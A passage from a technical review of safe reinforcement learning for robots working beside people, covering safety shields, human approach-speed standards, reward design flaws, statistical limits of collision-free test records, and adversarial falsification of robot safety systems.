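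The person's movement often accounts for most of the distance needed to stop a robot before contact. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of a robot that reacts within 4 milliseconds and stops in a tenth of a second. It needs 0.236 metres, of which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.166. The 0.236 metres doesn't include errors in locating the person or how far a hand can get before the sensor detects it. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 moves the formulas for this distance from a separate technical specification into a binding annex.

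### Slow decisions and fast checks

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield that makes this kind of check for an arm controlled by reinforcement learning. Five times a second, the learner chooses a target angle for each joint, at most 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from the current one. The shield checks the motion 250 times a second, or 50 times per decision.

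The learner can make decisions slowly because moving around a person takes seconds, but the shield must check more often because it has to allow for anything the worker could do before the next check. If it checked only once per learner decision, every 0.2 seconds, a hand could travel 0.9 metres in that time plus the 0.25 seconds the arm needs to brake. Checking every 4 milliseconds reduces this to about 0.51 metres, so the arm can work much closer to the worker.

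A planner turns each target into an intended trajectory with gentle accelerations. For every check, the shield also plans a failsafe trajectory that brings the arm to a complete stop. The arm brakes along the path it was already following, so an emergency stop doesn't swing it sideways into something else.

The failsafe trajectory uses the hardest braking the manufacturer allows, 10 radians per second squared instead of the usual 2. At the published limits, a joint moving at its top speed of 2 radians per second can stop in about 0.23 seconds. With the usual limits it would need about 1.1 seconds, and a person's hand could move more than 2 metres in that time.

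The arm starts each 4-millisecond step with a tested failsafe trajectory, a stopping motion it can begin when the step ends. During the step, the shield plans one further step of the intended trajectory, followed by a full stop. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through and the space the worker could reach before the arm stops. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the further step and the shield stores the new stopping motion. If they overlap, the arm begins the stopping motion stored earlier. The shield keeps checking while the arm brakes, so the arm can speed up again if the worker pulls back.

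To keep the geometry simple, the shield encloses each limb and each robot link in a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their centre lines is no more than the sum of their radii. For example, a forearm capsule with a radius of 5 centimetres grows to a radius of 57 centimetres when the shield adds 52 centimetres of possible movement. If the nearest robot link has a radius of 8 centimetres, the centre lines must stay more than 65 centimetres apart. A full check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

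The safety argument is the same as for Kiemel and Kröger's braking filter, an induction from a stationary start that holds whatever the policy chooses. Kiemel and Kröger assumed that only the arms moved, whereas this check covers every movement the worker could make within the speed limit.

### Tests with a recorded worker

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a six-jointed arm mounted on a workbench. The simulated worker's movements came from a motion-capture recording of a person walking up to a table and using a wrench. To vary the scene, they shifted the starting position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and the starting time by up to a second. The learner received the positions of the worker's head and wrists relative to the gripper. An episode lasted at most 100 decisions, or 20 seconds.

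In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions, some of which the worker blocked. Without the shield, the arm hit the worker in about 20 per cent of episodes. With the shield, there were no collisions while the arm was moving. The arm reached the target in about 65 per cent of episodes with or without the shield, but learned slightly faster without it. About 10 per cent of the shielded episodes ended when the worker touched the stationary arm, and 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the worker was in the way.

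In the second experiment, the worker stood on the shortest path to a target that the arm could always reach by another route. The unshielded arm hit the worker in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25 per cent of episodes later. It never learned to reach the target, whereas the shielded arm learned to move around the worker. Thumm and Althoff conclude that a shield can improve learning where collisions are likely, because episodes no longer end at the first mistake.

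This explanation is plausible, but the reward may also have contributed. The learner received −1 at every step and 0 on reaching the target, and a collision ended the episode. The learner can therefore gain by crashing early, as the turntable arm did. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a collision at the fifth step gives a return of −4.9, while reaching the target at the 25th gives −21.4. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus for varied actions, but with the published settings this bonus can't exceed about 0.83 per step, so it never offsets the −1. The remark that termination makes a collision penalty unnecessary is therefore wrong for this reward.

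Thumm and Althoff tried a large collision penalty and faster decisions for the unshielded arm, but neither helped. They don't give the size of the penalty or the results. The shielded arm still has the same incentive, because it can end the episode early by waiting where the worker will bump into it. They don't examine whether the arm learned to do this.

A single recording is enough to show that the software works as designed. But the simulated worker's position was always known exactly, and the worker never reacted to the arm, so the recording can't show how often a real worker would break the assumptions behind the proof.

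### How fast can a person move?

The limit of 2 metres per second comes from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on where to place light curtains and other safeguards. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced it in November 2024. The new edition applies to people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. According to the standard, other kinds of approach can also be faster than its values. The values are based on practical experience, so 2 metres per second is an engineering convention rather than the maximum speed of a hand.

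Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is the approach speed, 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms or 1,600 for walking. T is the time from detection to a complete stop. D_DS is how far a part of the body can reach past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z allows for other factors, such as measurement error. If K is 2,000, T is 0.25 seconds, D_DS is zero and Z is 20 millimetres, the result is 520 millimetres.

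Because this distance is more than 500 millimetres, the standard allows the integrator to repeat the calculation with a speed of 1,600 millimetres per second. That gives 420 millimetres, which must be rounded up to 500. The permitted distance is therefore slightly shorter than a hand moving at 2 metres per second would require, so the formula doesn't always treat that speed as a strict physical limit.

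The new edition also adds a term for hazards, such as grippers, that move while the machine is stopping. For a gripper moving at 1 metre per second, with the delay and braking rate used above, the term is 150 millimetres, the same as in the table. An integrator relying on the 2010 edition would need to redo the calculation.

A hand that moves at 3 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in a quarter of a second, which is 0.25 metres more than the shield allows for. The robot may still miss the hand, depending on where both are going, but the proof no longer rules out a collision. A worker who trips and throws out an arm could exceed the shield's limit.

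The assumed human speed varies in later work from the same group. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) assume in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second. This reduces the space the worker is assumed to reach by a fifth, but 1.6 metres per second is the standard's walking speed, and the standard gives a higher speed for hands.

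### Tracking, braking and standing still

The proof also requires the position of every body part to within a known error. Thumm and Althoff suggest a motion-capture system, which often requires workers to wear markers. A light curtain would work too, but the arm would have to move more cautiously because a curtain detects only that someone has crossed it. The proof must also allow for the age of each measurement, because a hand can move 10 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

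In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced the markers with cameras. One neural network locates the body's joints in the images and another predicts where they will be over the next 0.4 seconds. The researchers measured the prediction errors on recordings not used in training, then drew a sphere around each predicted joint large enough to contain the true position in 99.99 per cent of those cases. This method, called conformal prediction, works for any predictor, provided that new situations resemble the ones used to measure the errors.

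The typical predicted region was 7.6 times smaller in volume than one that assumed 2 metres per second in every direction, so an arm could get much closer to a person before having to stop. However, the guarantee is then only probabilistic. From 265 billion simulated placements of a person around the robot, the researchers calculated at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in a million hours. This is just inside the range for performance level d, the reliability that collaborative robots commonly have to meet.

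The calculation assumes that a person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes in each hour. The figure would probably be higher at the turntable, where the worker loads castings all day. The researchers also removed all test movements faster than 2 metres per second, so the result does not show how often people exceed that speed. The smaller regions reduced safety somewhat, since the upper limit on the failure rate was about six times lower when the researchers combined the same cameras with the older worst-case prediction.

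Performance level d also has requirements that this system doesn't meet. The system has no backup if a camera or computer fails, and it assumes that exactly one person is present. If the image looks unfamiliar, it substitutes an earlier prediction, whose errors the researchers hadn't measured. Processing takes a median of 66 milliseconds, with no guaranteed maximum. In tests with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it, but the paper doesn't report the number of tests.

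The arm also has to move as planned. Thumm and Althoff assumed that it follows its trajectory exactly, but no physical arm does. The 2024 framework instead assumes a known maximum error and enlarges the robot's capsules to cover it. An integrator would have to measure that error with the heaviest casting in the gripper and make sure the capsules enclose the casting too.

In the 2022 simulation, the workbench was the only fixed obstacle. If the arm would hit it in the target position, the system picked random new targets until one was clear. The turntable cell also has fixtures, milling machines and a second arm, and a proof of safety for people doesn't cover collisions with this equipment.

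The last assumption is that a stationary robot is safe. Thumm and Althoff call contact with a stopped arm a "safe collision", and the shield can't prevent it because the worker is the one moving. Bumping into a smooth arm may cause a bruise, but the injury could be more serious if the gripper holds a freshly milled casting with sharp edges. The proof shows only that the arm won't be moving when the worker reaches it, so the integrator still has to consider what the worker might touch.

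### Fewer emergency stops

A shield that stops the robot too often is of little use in production. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues compared several methods using motion-capture recordings of six people doing jobs at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They simulated how much of its planned motion the robot would have completed beside each person, compared with a robot that never stopped.

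A robot that stopped whenever someone came within 1.17 metres of its base completed only 7 per cent of its motion. With the 2022 shield, which stops the robot at the last possible moment, it completed 59 per cent in simulation and 56 per cent in a test with a real arm. Tracking each limb therefore recovers much of the time lost to a fixed zone, but the arm still loses about 40 per cent of its motion in close work. A newer version of the shield that permits gentle contact reached 93 per cent in simulation.

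The learner could also avoid these stops by choosing better actions. The obvious method is to penalise it each time the shield intervenes. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried this in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated mobile robot that had to press buttons. A penalty of 0.01 made no difference. A penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid triggering the shield above all else, and its performance dropped sharply.

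They therefore developed two methods that correct the action before the shield has to intervene. Both check whether the robot's whole motion for one decision, and the stop that follows, would stay clear of the space the person could reach. If the check fails, proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes. Proactive projection keeps the arm moving towards its intended position but shortens the movement until it passes. If neither finds an acceptable action, the robot performs a neutral one, such as staying where it is. These checks affect how smoothly the robot moves but not its safety, because the shield is still running.

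Both methods were tested on a simulated arm reaching for targets near a person. With the shield alone, emergency stops occurred in up to 7.5 per cent of decisions at the start of training and 2.5 per cent after it. Both methods cut the rate to about 0.25 per cent. Replacement had no effect on performance, and projection reduced it slightly.

A third approach, which requires the learner to keep the number of interventions below a limit, didn't produce a useful policy for this task even after extensive tuning. It worked better on simple mobile robots, where replacement did worse because random sampling often failed to find a safe action. Projection was effective in both settings, so it is the more promising choice for a crowded cell.

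The button task also shows that a full stop isn't always safe. If a robot is standing on a permitted button when that button becomes forbidden, it breaks the rule without moving. The shield couldn't cover this case, so the researchers left the buttons out of its checks. A robot cell could have a similar problem if an arm stops in the path of a turntable that keeps rotating.

Finally, they ran the trained policies on a real Schunk arm beside a person. They describe the corrected motions as smoother, with fewer interventions, but give no figures for these tests.

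### Human-Robot Gym

The early experiments used one recorded movement and one kind of task. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) provides a simulation with eight tasks, seven types of robot arm and a set of recordings for each task, so that researchers can compare learning methods under the same safety rules. It includes a version of the 2022 shield called SaRA shield, after the group's tool for calculating the space a person can reach.

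The shield has two modes. In SSM mode, it stops the arm before contact is possible. Power and force limiting (PFL) mode allows contact, since a robot can't hand over an object without coming close enough to touch the person, but the shield first slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second. At that speed, the arm takes two seconds to move one centimetre. In both modes, the arm can move at full speed as long as the shield finds no possible collision.

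When a simulated person has to wait for the robot, Human-Robot Gym plays a short section of the recorded human motion forwards and backwards at varying speeds until the robot has finished its part of the task. Freezing the recording would leave the person unnaturally still, and looping it would make the person's pose jump at each restart.

The researchers trained policies for six of the eight tasks:

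| Task | Shield mode | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | SSM | 12 | Solved |
| Picking up and placing an object | SSM | 12 | Nearly 100% success with the best method |
| Lifting an object together | SSM | 9 | Partly solved |
| Handing an object to a person | PFL | 15 | Partly solved |
| Taking an object from a person | PFL | 11 | Not solved |
| Stacking objects together | SSM | 8 | Not solved |

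The harder tasks combine difficult handling with more complex human movement. The shield can keep an arm from hitting someone, but it doesn't help the arm detect when a person is ready to let go of an object.

The best results for picking and placing came from rewarding the learner for choosing actions similar to those of a hand-written control program, which it eventually outperformed. This extra reward made no difference in tasks such as reaching and lifting, where the ordinary reward already reflected progress at every step. The method also needs a program that can suggest an action in every situation, and a factory that already has one may gain little from replacing it.

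Thumm, Trost and Althoff also tested whether the policies had merely memorised the recordings. For the lifting task, they trained on seven recordings and tested on the other two, repeating this with five splits. Reward and success were only slightly lower on the unfamiliar recordings. This is encouraging, but all nine recordings show the same task in the same laboratory, so the test doesn't measure how well a policy would adapt to a new worker in a factory. With the shield in place, a policy that failed to adapt would mostly just lose time, provided that the new worker stays within the speed limit and the sensors track every limb.

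## How have robots learned to work with people and touch them safely?

A shield can stop an arm in front of a worker, but the arm still has work to do. Researchers have trained robots to take another route, approach more gently or do a different job in the meantime. Some tested their robots beside real people, while others used recorded movements or a scripted figure. Only some of the robots had a separate safeguard in case the learner made a mistake.

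### Pulling a part away from the worker

Workers who dismantle refrigerators pry the magnetic gasket off each door with a screwdriver, which can injure them over time. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning within a Human-Robot Disassembly Environment*, Elguea-Aguinaco, Serrano-Muñoz and colleagues (2022) simplified this job to a test in which a robot arm has to pull a peg out of a slot, towards the side that is clear of the worker's hand.

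At each step, the policy receives the positions of the gripper, the slot and the hand, the forces on the slot, and how far the peg has come out. The reward rises as the peg comes out and falls with time, and moving 1 centimetre closer to the hand costs 10. Extracting the peg earns 200 and ends the episode. The episode ends with a penalty of 100 if the arm pulls too hard, twists the peg too far, runs out of time or comes within 20 centimetres of the hand. (The printed formula penalises distances above 20 centimetres, which must be a misprint.)

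The researchers compared three learning algorithms in simulation, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) did best. It succeeded in 88 per cent of episodes with a still hand and 76 per cent of those with hand movements recorded in virtual reality. When it failed with a moving hand, the peg usually stayed in the slot. The arm pulled the peg out on the worker's side in fewer than 3 per cent of these failures, or under 1 per cent of all episodes.

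They then ran the PPO policy on two physical arms, a KUKA and a Franka Panda, with a real person's hand beside the slot. Each arm made 600 attempts, half with the hand still and half with it moving as it would in a disassembly plant. With the loosest pegs, the KUKA succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts and the Panda in 93 per cent. With tighter pegs, both succeeded in about 84 per cent.

Neither arm hit the person, but the researchers don't report how close the arms came. A separate controller stopped the robot if the force exceeded 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. Because this would only have softened a collision, the absence of collisions is evidence that the policy worked, though the person's own caution may also have helped. The camera tracked only the right hand, so the policy had no information about the left hand or the head.

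An engineer could also write "pull away from the hand" as a one-line rule. Elguea-Aguinaco and colleagues compared their policy only with an earlier learned one that ignored people, so their results don't show that the robot needed to learn to avoid people. Learning is probably more useful for pulling out the peg, because friction and alignment vary from one peg to the next.

### Choosing among prepared paths

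In *Combined Bi-RRT and Q-Learning path-planning in collaborative environments*, Pelosi, Grieco and colleagues (2025) gave the learner fewer choices. Before training, a conventional planner calculated a network of paths from a fixed start to a fixed target, all clear of stationary obstacles. The network has 131 points and 331 permitted moves, including the option to wait at any point. The learner chooses each move based on the arm's current point and which of 30 cubes, each with 30-centimetre sides, is nearest the worker's hand.

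This gives 4,031 possible situations, few enough for Q-learning to store the estimated return for each move in a table instead of a neural network. An engineer could inspect every entry before the robot runs.

The reward favours points near the target and penalises points near the hand. At distances of up to 26 centimetres, the penalty comes from

R = 50 · d · ln(d / 52)

where d is the distance in centimetres from the gripper to the centre of the hand's cube. A collision, where d is 0, costs 1,000. The formula has an odd property. The penalty is about 955 at 20 centimetres but only 585 at 5, so moving closer can cost less. This does little harm if the software treats every point inside the hand's cube as a collision, since points in other cubes are at least 15 centimetres from its centre.

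Pelosi and colleagues trained the learner on recorded human movements and tested it on ten new recordings, where it always avoided the occupied cubes. They then made 31 runs on an ABB GoFa, an arm designed for use near people. Nobody was present in one run, and in the other 30 a real hand stayed still, moved in a straight line or moved freely.

There were no collisions, but the gripper came within 26 centimetres of the hand in two runs. The learner treats the hand as being at the centre of its cube, although it can be anywhere inside. The learner also chooses each move from the hand's current position, without predicting where the hand will go. The 26-centimetre distance is therefore a target that the learner can miss, and the researchers don't describe a separate safeguard to enforce it.

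The arm needed 18.5 seconds when nobody was in the way. In its slowest run it took 86.3 seconds, because it repeatedly waited for the hand to move.

Even so, these trials went further than some earlier work. Pelosi and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues (2021) tested their method, deep reinforcement learning with an added intrinsic reward, only in simulation.

### Several arms and a headset

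Avoiding collisions is harder when several arms share the space with a person, because an arm that moves away from the worker may move towards another arm. In *A Mixed-Reality-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Multi-Robot Safe Motion Generation* (2025), Li, Yin and colleagues use mixed reality, which overlays digital information on the user's view, to help the policy track the people, robots and tasks in such a cell. Li explains in an earlier doctoral thesis, *Human-in-the-loop robot motion generation for smart manufacturing* (2024), that the mixed-reality headset maps the real cell into the simulator, making it easier to transfer the policy to physical robots.

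The 2025 method also gives the learner a form of memory, rules out some actions, and adds an intrinsic reward that guides exploration.

Li and colleagues report high success rates across tasks that vary in difficulty and number of robots. A high success rate doesn't rule out collisions, as Hao's experiment with the pillars showed. Also, if the headset is the only sensor, a colleague who approaches from behind the wearer may not appear in the policy's observations.

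In *Towards safe motion planning for industrial human-robot interaction*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a related method that combines mixed reality with a digital twin, a computer model that mirrors the worker.

### When contact is the task

All of these methods try to keep the robot away from the person, but a robot can't pick a small screw off someone's palm without risking contact with the skin. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained an arm to make contact gently. The policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the position of the person's hand, and chooses how far to move the gripper at each step.

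Force enters through the reward. With the final settings, the main terms at the moment of contact add up to

R = 500 + 2 · (50 − F)

where F is the force on the hand in newtons. The limit is 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. Other terms encourage the arm to approach the hand, move smoothly and take smaller steps as it gets closer.

A touch of 5 newtons gets a reward of 590. A touch of 60 newtons breaks the limit but still gets 480, and the total becomes negative only above 300 newtons. The reward therefore favors gentle contact, but it is only slightly lower at 51 newtons than at 49.

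In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 newtons of force in 52 per cent of episodes. Adding the force term reduced this to 13 per cent. The final version, which gave force more weight and added the terms for smooth motion and smaller steps, reduced it to 0.2 per cent.

ContactRL completed 87 per cent of its simulated pickups. The researchers compared it with two algorithms that place a separate limit on expected violations. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) succeeded in 33 per cent of episodes and broke the force limit in 2.4 per cent. SAC-Lagrangian succeeded in 56 per cent and had the same violation rate as ContactRL, but its average force was higher (14.8 newtons compared with 9.9).

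The simulated hand was a flat plate weighing half a kilogram. Mulkana and colleagues list nine inputs to the policy, and force isn't one of them, so the arm seems to have learned to approach gently in general rather than to ease off when it meets resistance.

### Does limiting energy limit force?

For the physical robot, the researchers added a shield that limits the gripper's kinetic energy:

½mv² ≤ 0.30 joules

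With their mass of 0.93 kilograms, this allows a speed of about 0.8 metres per second. If the policy commands 1.2 metres per second, the shield reduces the speed to 0.8 and keeps the direction. The reduced speed is 160 times what Human-Robot Gym's shield permits when contact is possible.

Mulkana and colleagues state that the energy limit guarantees a force below 50 newtons. But the force also depends on how far the hand gives way. If the hand behaves like a spring, the peak force is

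F = 2E / x

where E is the energy and x is the distance the hand moves or compresses. To absorb 0.30 joules without exceeding 50 newtons, the hand has to give way by 12 millimetres. If it is resting on a table and gives way by only 6 millimetres, the force reaches 100 newtons.

The mass of 0.93 kilograms appears to leave out the arm's moving links, which also carry energy. An energy limit also doesn't restrict how hard a nearly stationary arm can press, so a slow gripper at the turntable could trap a hand against a fixture and keep pushing. The shield limits the commanded speed whatever the policy outputs, but the limit on force holds only under further assumptions about the arm and the hand.

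The forces in the physical tests were much lower. Twelve volunteers each held out five kinds of object in two hand positions, three times per combination, for a total of 360 handovers. The force stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 in 95 per cent of them. The complete system was therefore gentle under ordinary conditions, but it is unclear what happens when the policy fails badly, because the researchers don't report how often the shield had to intervene.

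They also don't report a success rate for the handovers. In 30 separate reaching tests, only half of the movements ended within a centimetre of the target. The average vertical error was 4.2 centimetres, which is large when the object is a screw. The researchers had told the volunteers to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. A worker looking at the next casting might not do that.

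Allowing contact also makes mistakes harder to detect. The disassembly robot can stop at any force above 3 newtons, but that limit would have interrupted some of the ContactRL handovers. A robot that has to touch people needs another way to distinguish intended from accidental contact, such as checking where the contact occurs. It also needs a limit on pressure, since a screw tip can hurt at a force that would be harmless from a flat block.

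### Working at the other end of the bench

A robot can also avoid a worker by choosing the right job. For a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Proactive Human Avoidance in Collaborative Logistics*, Marzi trained a scheduler for a packing station. A robot arm on a rail puts pneumatic parts into boxes and the boxes into crates, while a worker restocks the bench and closes the lids. The station exists in a laboratory, but Marzi trained and tested the scheduler only in a simulated copy.

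Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows the arm when the worker is within 1.5 metres and stops it when the worker is less than 0.5 metres away. Most jobs take between 20 and 26 seconds, and the arm can't switch jobs partway through. The scheduler therefore has to either choose a job that will keep the arm clear of the worker throughout or wait.

It uses PPO with an action mask that removes impossible jobs but not jobs near the worker. Coming within 0.5 metres of the worker brings a penalty of 10 and ends the training episode. The penalty for waiting is 0.03 per second, or 0.6 for 20 seconds. Based on these penalties alone, a 20-second wait would be worthwhile if it avoided a more than 6 per cent chance of a stop. The actual threshold is lower because a stop in training also forfeits all later rewards.

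The scheduler learned to work at the opposite end of the bench. When the worker walks towards one end, the arm may switch to the gripper it needs for jobs at the other. Marzi compared this scheduler with one trained without the proximity penalty:

| Scheduler | Time to fill three crates | Crates per hour | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without proximity penalty | 24.3 minutes | 7.4 | 19.8 |
| With proximity penalty | 26.7 minutes | 6.7 | 0.5 |

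The scheduler that kept triggering speed and separation monitoring (SSM) stops finished 2.4 minutes sooner than the one that avoided them, so each avoided stop added about 7.5 seconds. This conflicts with Marzi's premise that SSM stops reduce output. The case for penalizing stops is therefore that the work is smoother and more predictable for the person, which is plausible, but no real worker took part in the tests.

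The simulated worker was a box that moved at a constant 0.7 metres per second and chose at random among the available jobs. The scheduler received the worker's current goal. In a real cell, it would have to infer the goal from movement, and Marzi notes that a person walking along the corridor could be going to fetch parts or to close a box. A wrong guess would probably cause more stops, but not a collision if the SSM system works correctly.

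### A robot that corrects its partner

The worker at the packing station can do the jobs in any order, but in a joint assembly the worker's choice can affect what the robot has to do next. In *Robust Assembly Sequence Generation in a Human-Robot Collaborative Workcell by Reinforcement Learning*, Antonelli, Zeng and colleagues (2021) studied a person and a small UR3 arm fastening flanges to a base. The base is symmetrical, so starting from the left or the right gives the same result.

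The robot learned a sequence by Q-learning, and the researchers then simulated a worker who departed from it. In some cases, the robot switched to another valid sequence. When the worker put a flange in the wrong row of holes, the robot removed the flange and continued.

The robot also undid correct work when the worker began at the far end of the base, removing a correctly placed flange and returning to its preferred sequence. If the worker continued from the far end, the robot dismantled that work too. Antonelli and colleagues explain that the robot hadn't explored this sequence enough in training, and warn that larger assemblies would have too many sequences to explore fully.

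They suggested that future research treat the worker as an opponent, so that the robot would learn to finish the assembly whatever the worker did. Alessio, Aliev and Antonelli (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Assembly Sequence Definition*, tried this with two PPO learners, one playing the robot and the other the worker. Both move through a grid in which each route represents an order of assembly. The robot earns a reward of 5 for reaching its preferred final state, and the simulated worker earns 5 for reaching a different one. If they collide, the robot gains 1 and the worker loses 1.

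By the end of training, the simulated worker had given up its own goal and followed the robot's route, because training penalised it for getting in the robot's way. Alessio and colleagues conclude that a robot can force a person to follow the right sequence. But a real worker doesn't learn from those penalties and may push the arm aside or switch it off.

The worker also may not have been making a mistake. The worker's goal is state 10 and the robot's is state 20. In the 2021 study, both numbers stand for correct assemblies, and state 10 ends the optimal sequence. If the numbering is the same here, the robot learned to block a valid choice.

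Rewarding a "collision" does no harm in the grid, where it involves only two markers, but on a physical robot it would encourage the arm to move into the worker's path. Each learner also loses 10 for standing still, although waiting is often the safest thing a robot can do near a person. The researchers don't report production times or safety stops and didn't test the method on a physical robot.

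### Who gives way?

| Study | Person in the tests | Separate safeguard | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elguea-Aguinaco and colleagues | Recorded hand in simulation, real hand on the robots | Stop above 3 newtons | The robot pulls towards the free side |
| Pelosi and colleagues | Recorded movements in simulation, real hand on the robot | None described | The robot changes path or waits |
| Mulkana and colleagues | Flat plate in simulation, 12 volunteers on the robot | Energy limit | The robot limits its speed but still approaches |
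| Marzi | Scripted worker with a known goal | SSM, in simulation | The robot changes jobs or waits |
| Antonelli and colleagues | Simulated changes to the sequence | None described | The robot adapts to some valid sequences |
| Alessio and colleagues | A second learner | None described | The worker |

Giving the worker priority can mean that the robot leaves the worker enough space or that it accepts the worker's decisions, and a cell can do one without the other. For example, if the worker at the turntable clamps a casting backwards, the arm can leave it in the fixture and show a warning, rather than collect it as it is or reach in to correct it while the worker's hands are there.

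The worker can also communicate decisions explicitly. In *Human Aware Robot Collaborative Task Planning Using Artificial Potential Field*, a person uses hand gestures and voice commands to work with an assembly arm and a smaller helper robot. This reduces the need to infer the person's goal from movement, although the robot can still misinterpret a gesture.

Giving the worker absolute priority over space can cause starvation, as it can when one arm has absolute priority over another. The GoFa would wait indefinitely if someone rested a hand beside its target and no other path was available. A penalty for waiting might eventually make the learner move closer while the hand is still there. It would be safer for the arm to keep waiting while a separate program prompts the worker to move or gives the arm another job.

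## What would show that a learned controller is safe enough to run?

A policy that never hits anything in simulation can still cause a collision in the factory. A simulator usually gives the policy the exact current position of every object, but a camera in the turntable cell might place a casting 1 centimetre from its true position. If the measurement is 50 milliseconds old, a gripper moving at 1 metre per second has travelled 5 centimetres since. The arm may also be a centimetre off its commanded path. In the worst case, these errors add up to 7 centimetres, more than the average clearance of 4.8 centimetres that Hao's more cautious policies kept from the pillars.

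Layout changes can cause larger errors. If a technician moves a fixture by 10 centimetres and nobody updates the model of the cell, every check that relies on the model uses the wrong position.

### Seven minutes on real robots

*Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* measured part of this gap with two mobile robots that tend machines. The policy was trained in a simulator and ran on the physical robots without further training. The robots drove in an arena 6 metres square, where boxes represented two machines and a drop-off area. Their arms were switched off, so arriving at a machine counted as collecting a part. The researchers capped the speed at 0.5 metres per second for safety.

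The policy had learned to issue 20 commands per second. The researchers tested it at 20, 40, 60 and 120 commands per second in one layout, and at 20, 40 and 60 in a harder one, where the drop-off area was in a corner and the robots had to pass close to each other. They ran each setting once for one minute, seven minutes in total. The robots completed the task in both layouts, and the only contact was a light touch against a box at 120 commands per second.

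The researchers also ran both layouts in simulation with added sensor noise, typically 10 centimetres in the robots' positions and 1 centimetre in the laser scanner's distances. In the harder layout, the robots averaged 0.4 collisions per run at 10 commands per second and none at rates above 20. Raising the rate from 10 to 120 also increased deliveries from 8.0 to 9.9 per run.

The physical robots showed a different trend. In the first layout, output rose at 40 commands per second and fell at higher rates. In the second, it dropped slightly with each increase above 20, and the robots came closer to each other. A physical robot touched something only at 120 commands per second, the rate an engineer would probably have picked using the simulator.

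The scan rate may be part of the explanation. The scanners deliver only 34 scans per second, so at 120 commands per second the policy issues three or four commands from the same scan. But the simulation used the same scan rate, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also point to delays in communication, position estimates and motor control, which the simulator omits or simplifies. They mention earlier work that trained policies with varying delays, including one that ran on a small physical car, but didn't use this method themselves.

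### What a clean test record proves

Seven minutes is too short to establish a collision rate, but even a much longer record without collisions proves less than it seems to. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a collision and the trials are independent. The probability of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

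(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 3,000 trials without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the turntable cell moves 1,000 castings a day, those trials take three days, and a rate of one collision a day is still compatible with the result. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take 3 million collision-free transfers, which is more than eight years at that pace. A single collision among the first 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

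The same calculation shows how much some of the earlier tests can establish:

| Test | Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots at 20 to 60 commands per second | 6 one-minute runs | 39% |
| Pelosi and colleagues, physical arm near a hand | 30 runs | 9.5% |
| Mulkana and colleagues, handovers within the force limit | 360 handovers | 0.8% |
| Kiemel and Kröger, simulated arms with a braking filter | 900 episodes | 0.3% |
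| Elguea-Aguinaco and colleagues, two physical arms near a hand | 1,200 attempts | 0.25% |

The first two rows use the exact formula, because 3/n is too high when n is small.

These bounds assume independent trials, and few tests meet that condition. Mulkana and colleagues' 360 handovers came from only 12 volunteers. If the risk depends mainly on how a person moves, the number of independent trials is closer to 12, and up to 22 per cent of people could still be at risk. The trials also have to resemble the work in the factory. Results from the day shift may not apply to a new worker on the night shift, and trials run before the policy was retrained no longer count.

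Running millions of trials in a simulator is practical, but the results only put an upper bound on the collision rate in simulation. Performance level d, the reliability that Thumm, Frei and colleagues aimed for with their camera system, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this by hardware testing alone would take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation.

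Engineers use the failure rates of a conventional safety circuit's components and the circuit's ability to detect faults to calculate how often it is likely to fail dangerously. A neural network's errors don't come from worn parts, so this calculation can't predict how often the network will choose a dangerous motion.

### A learner that plays the worker

Most random trials are harmless, so even a million of them might not include a movement that defeats a safeguard. An alternative, called falsification, is to search for such a movement. Reinforcement learning can do this if the learner controls a simulated worker and is rewarded when the robot hits the worker.

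Andersson and Kara (2021), in *Falsification of Robot Safety Systems using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at Chalmers University of Technology with the robot manufacturer ABB. They simulated a large ABB arm that followed a fixed program. The arm slowed by 80 per cent when someone entered a warning zone on the floor and halted when someone entered a stop zone. The learner controlled the simulated worker, choosing at each step how far to turn and whether to speed up or slow down. It earned a small reward for being near a fast-moving arm and a reward of 100 for a collision while the arm was moving.

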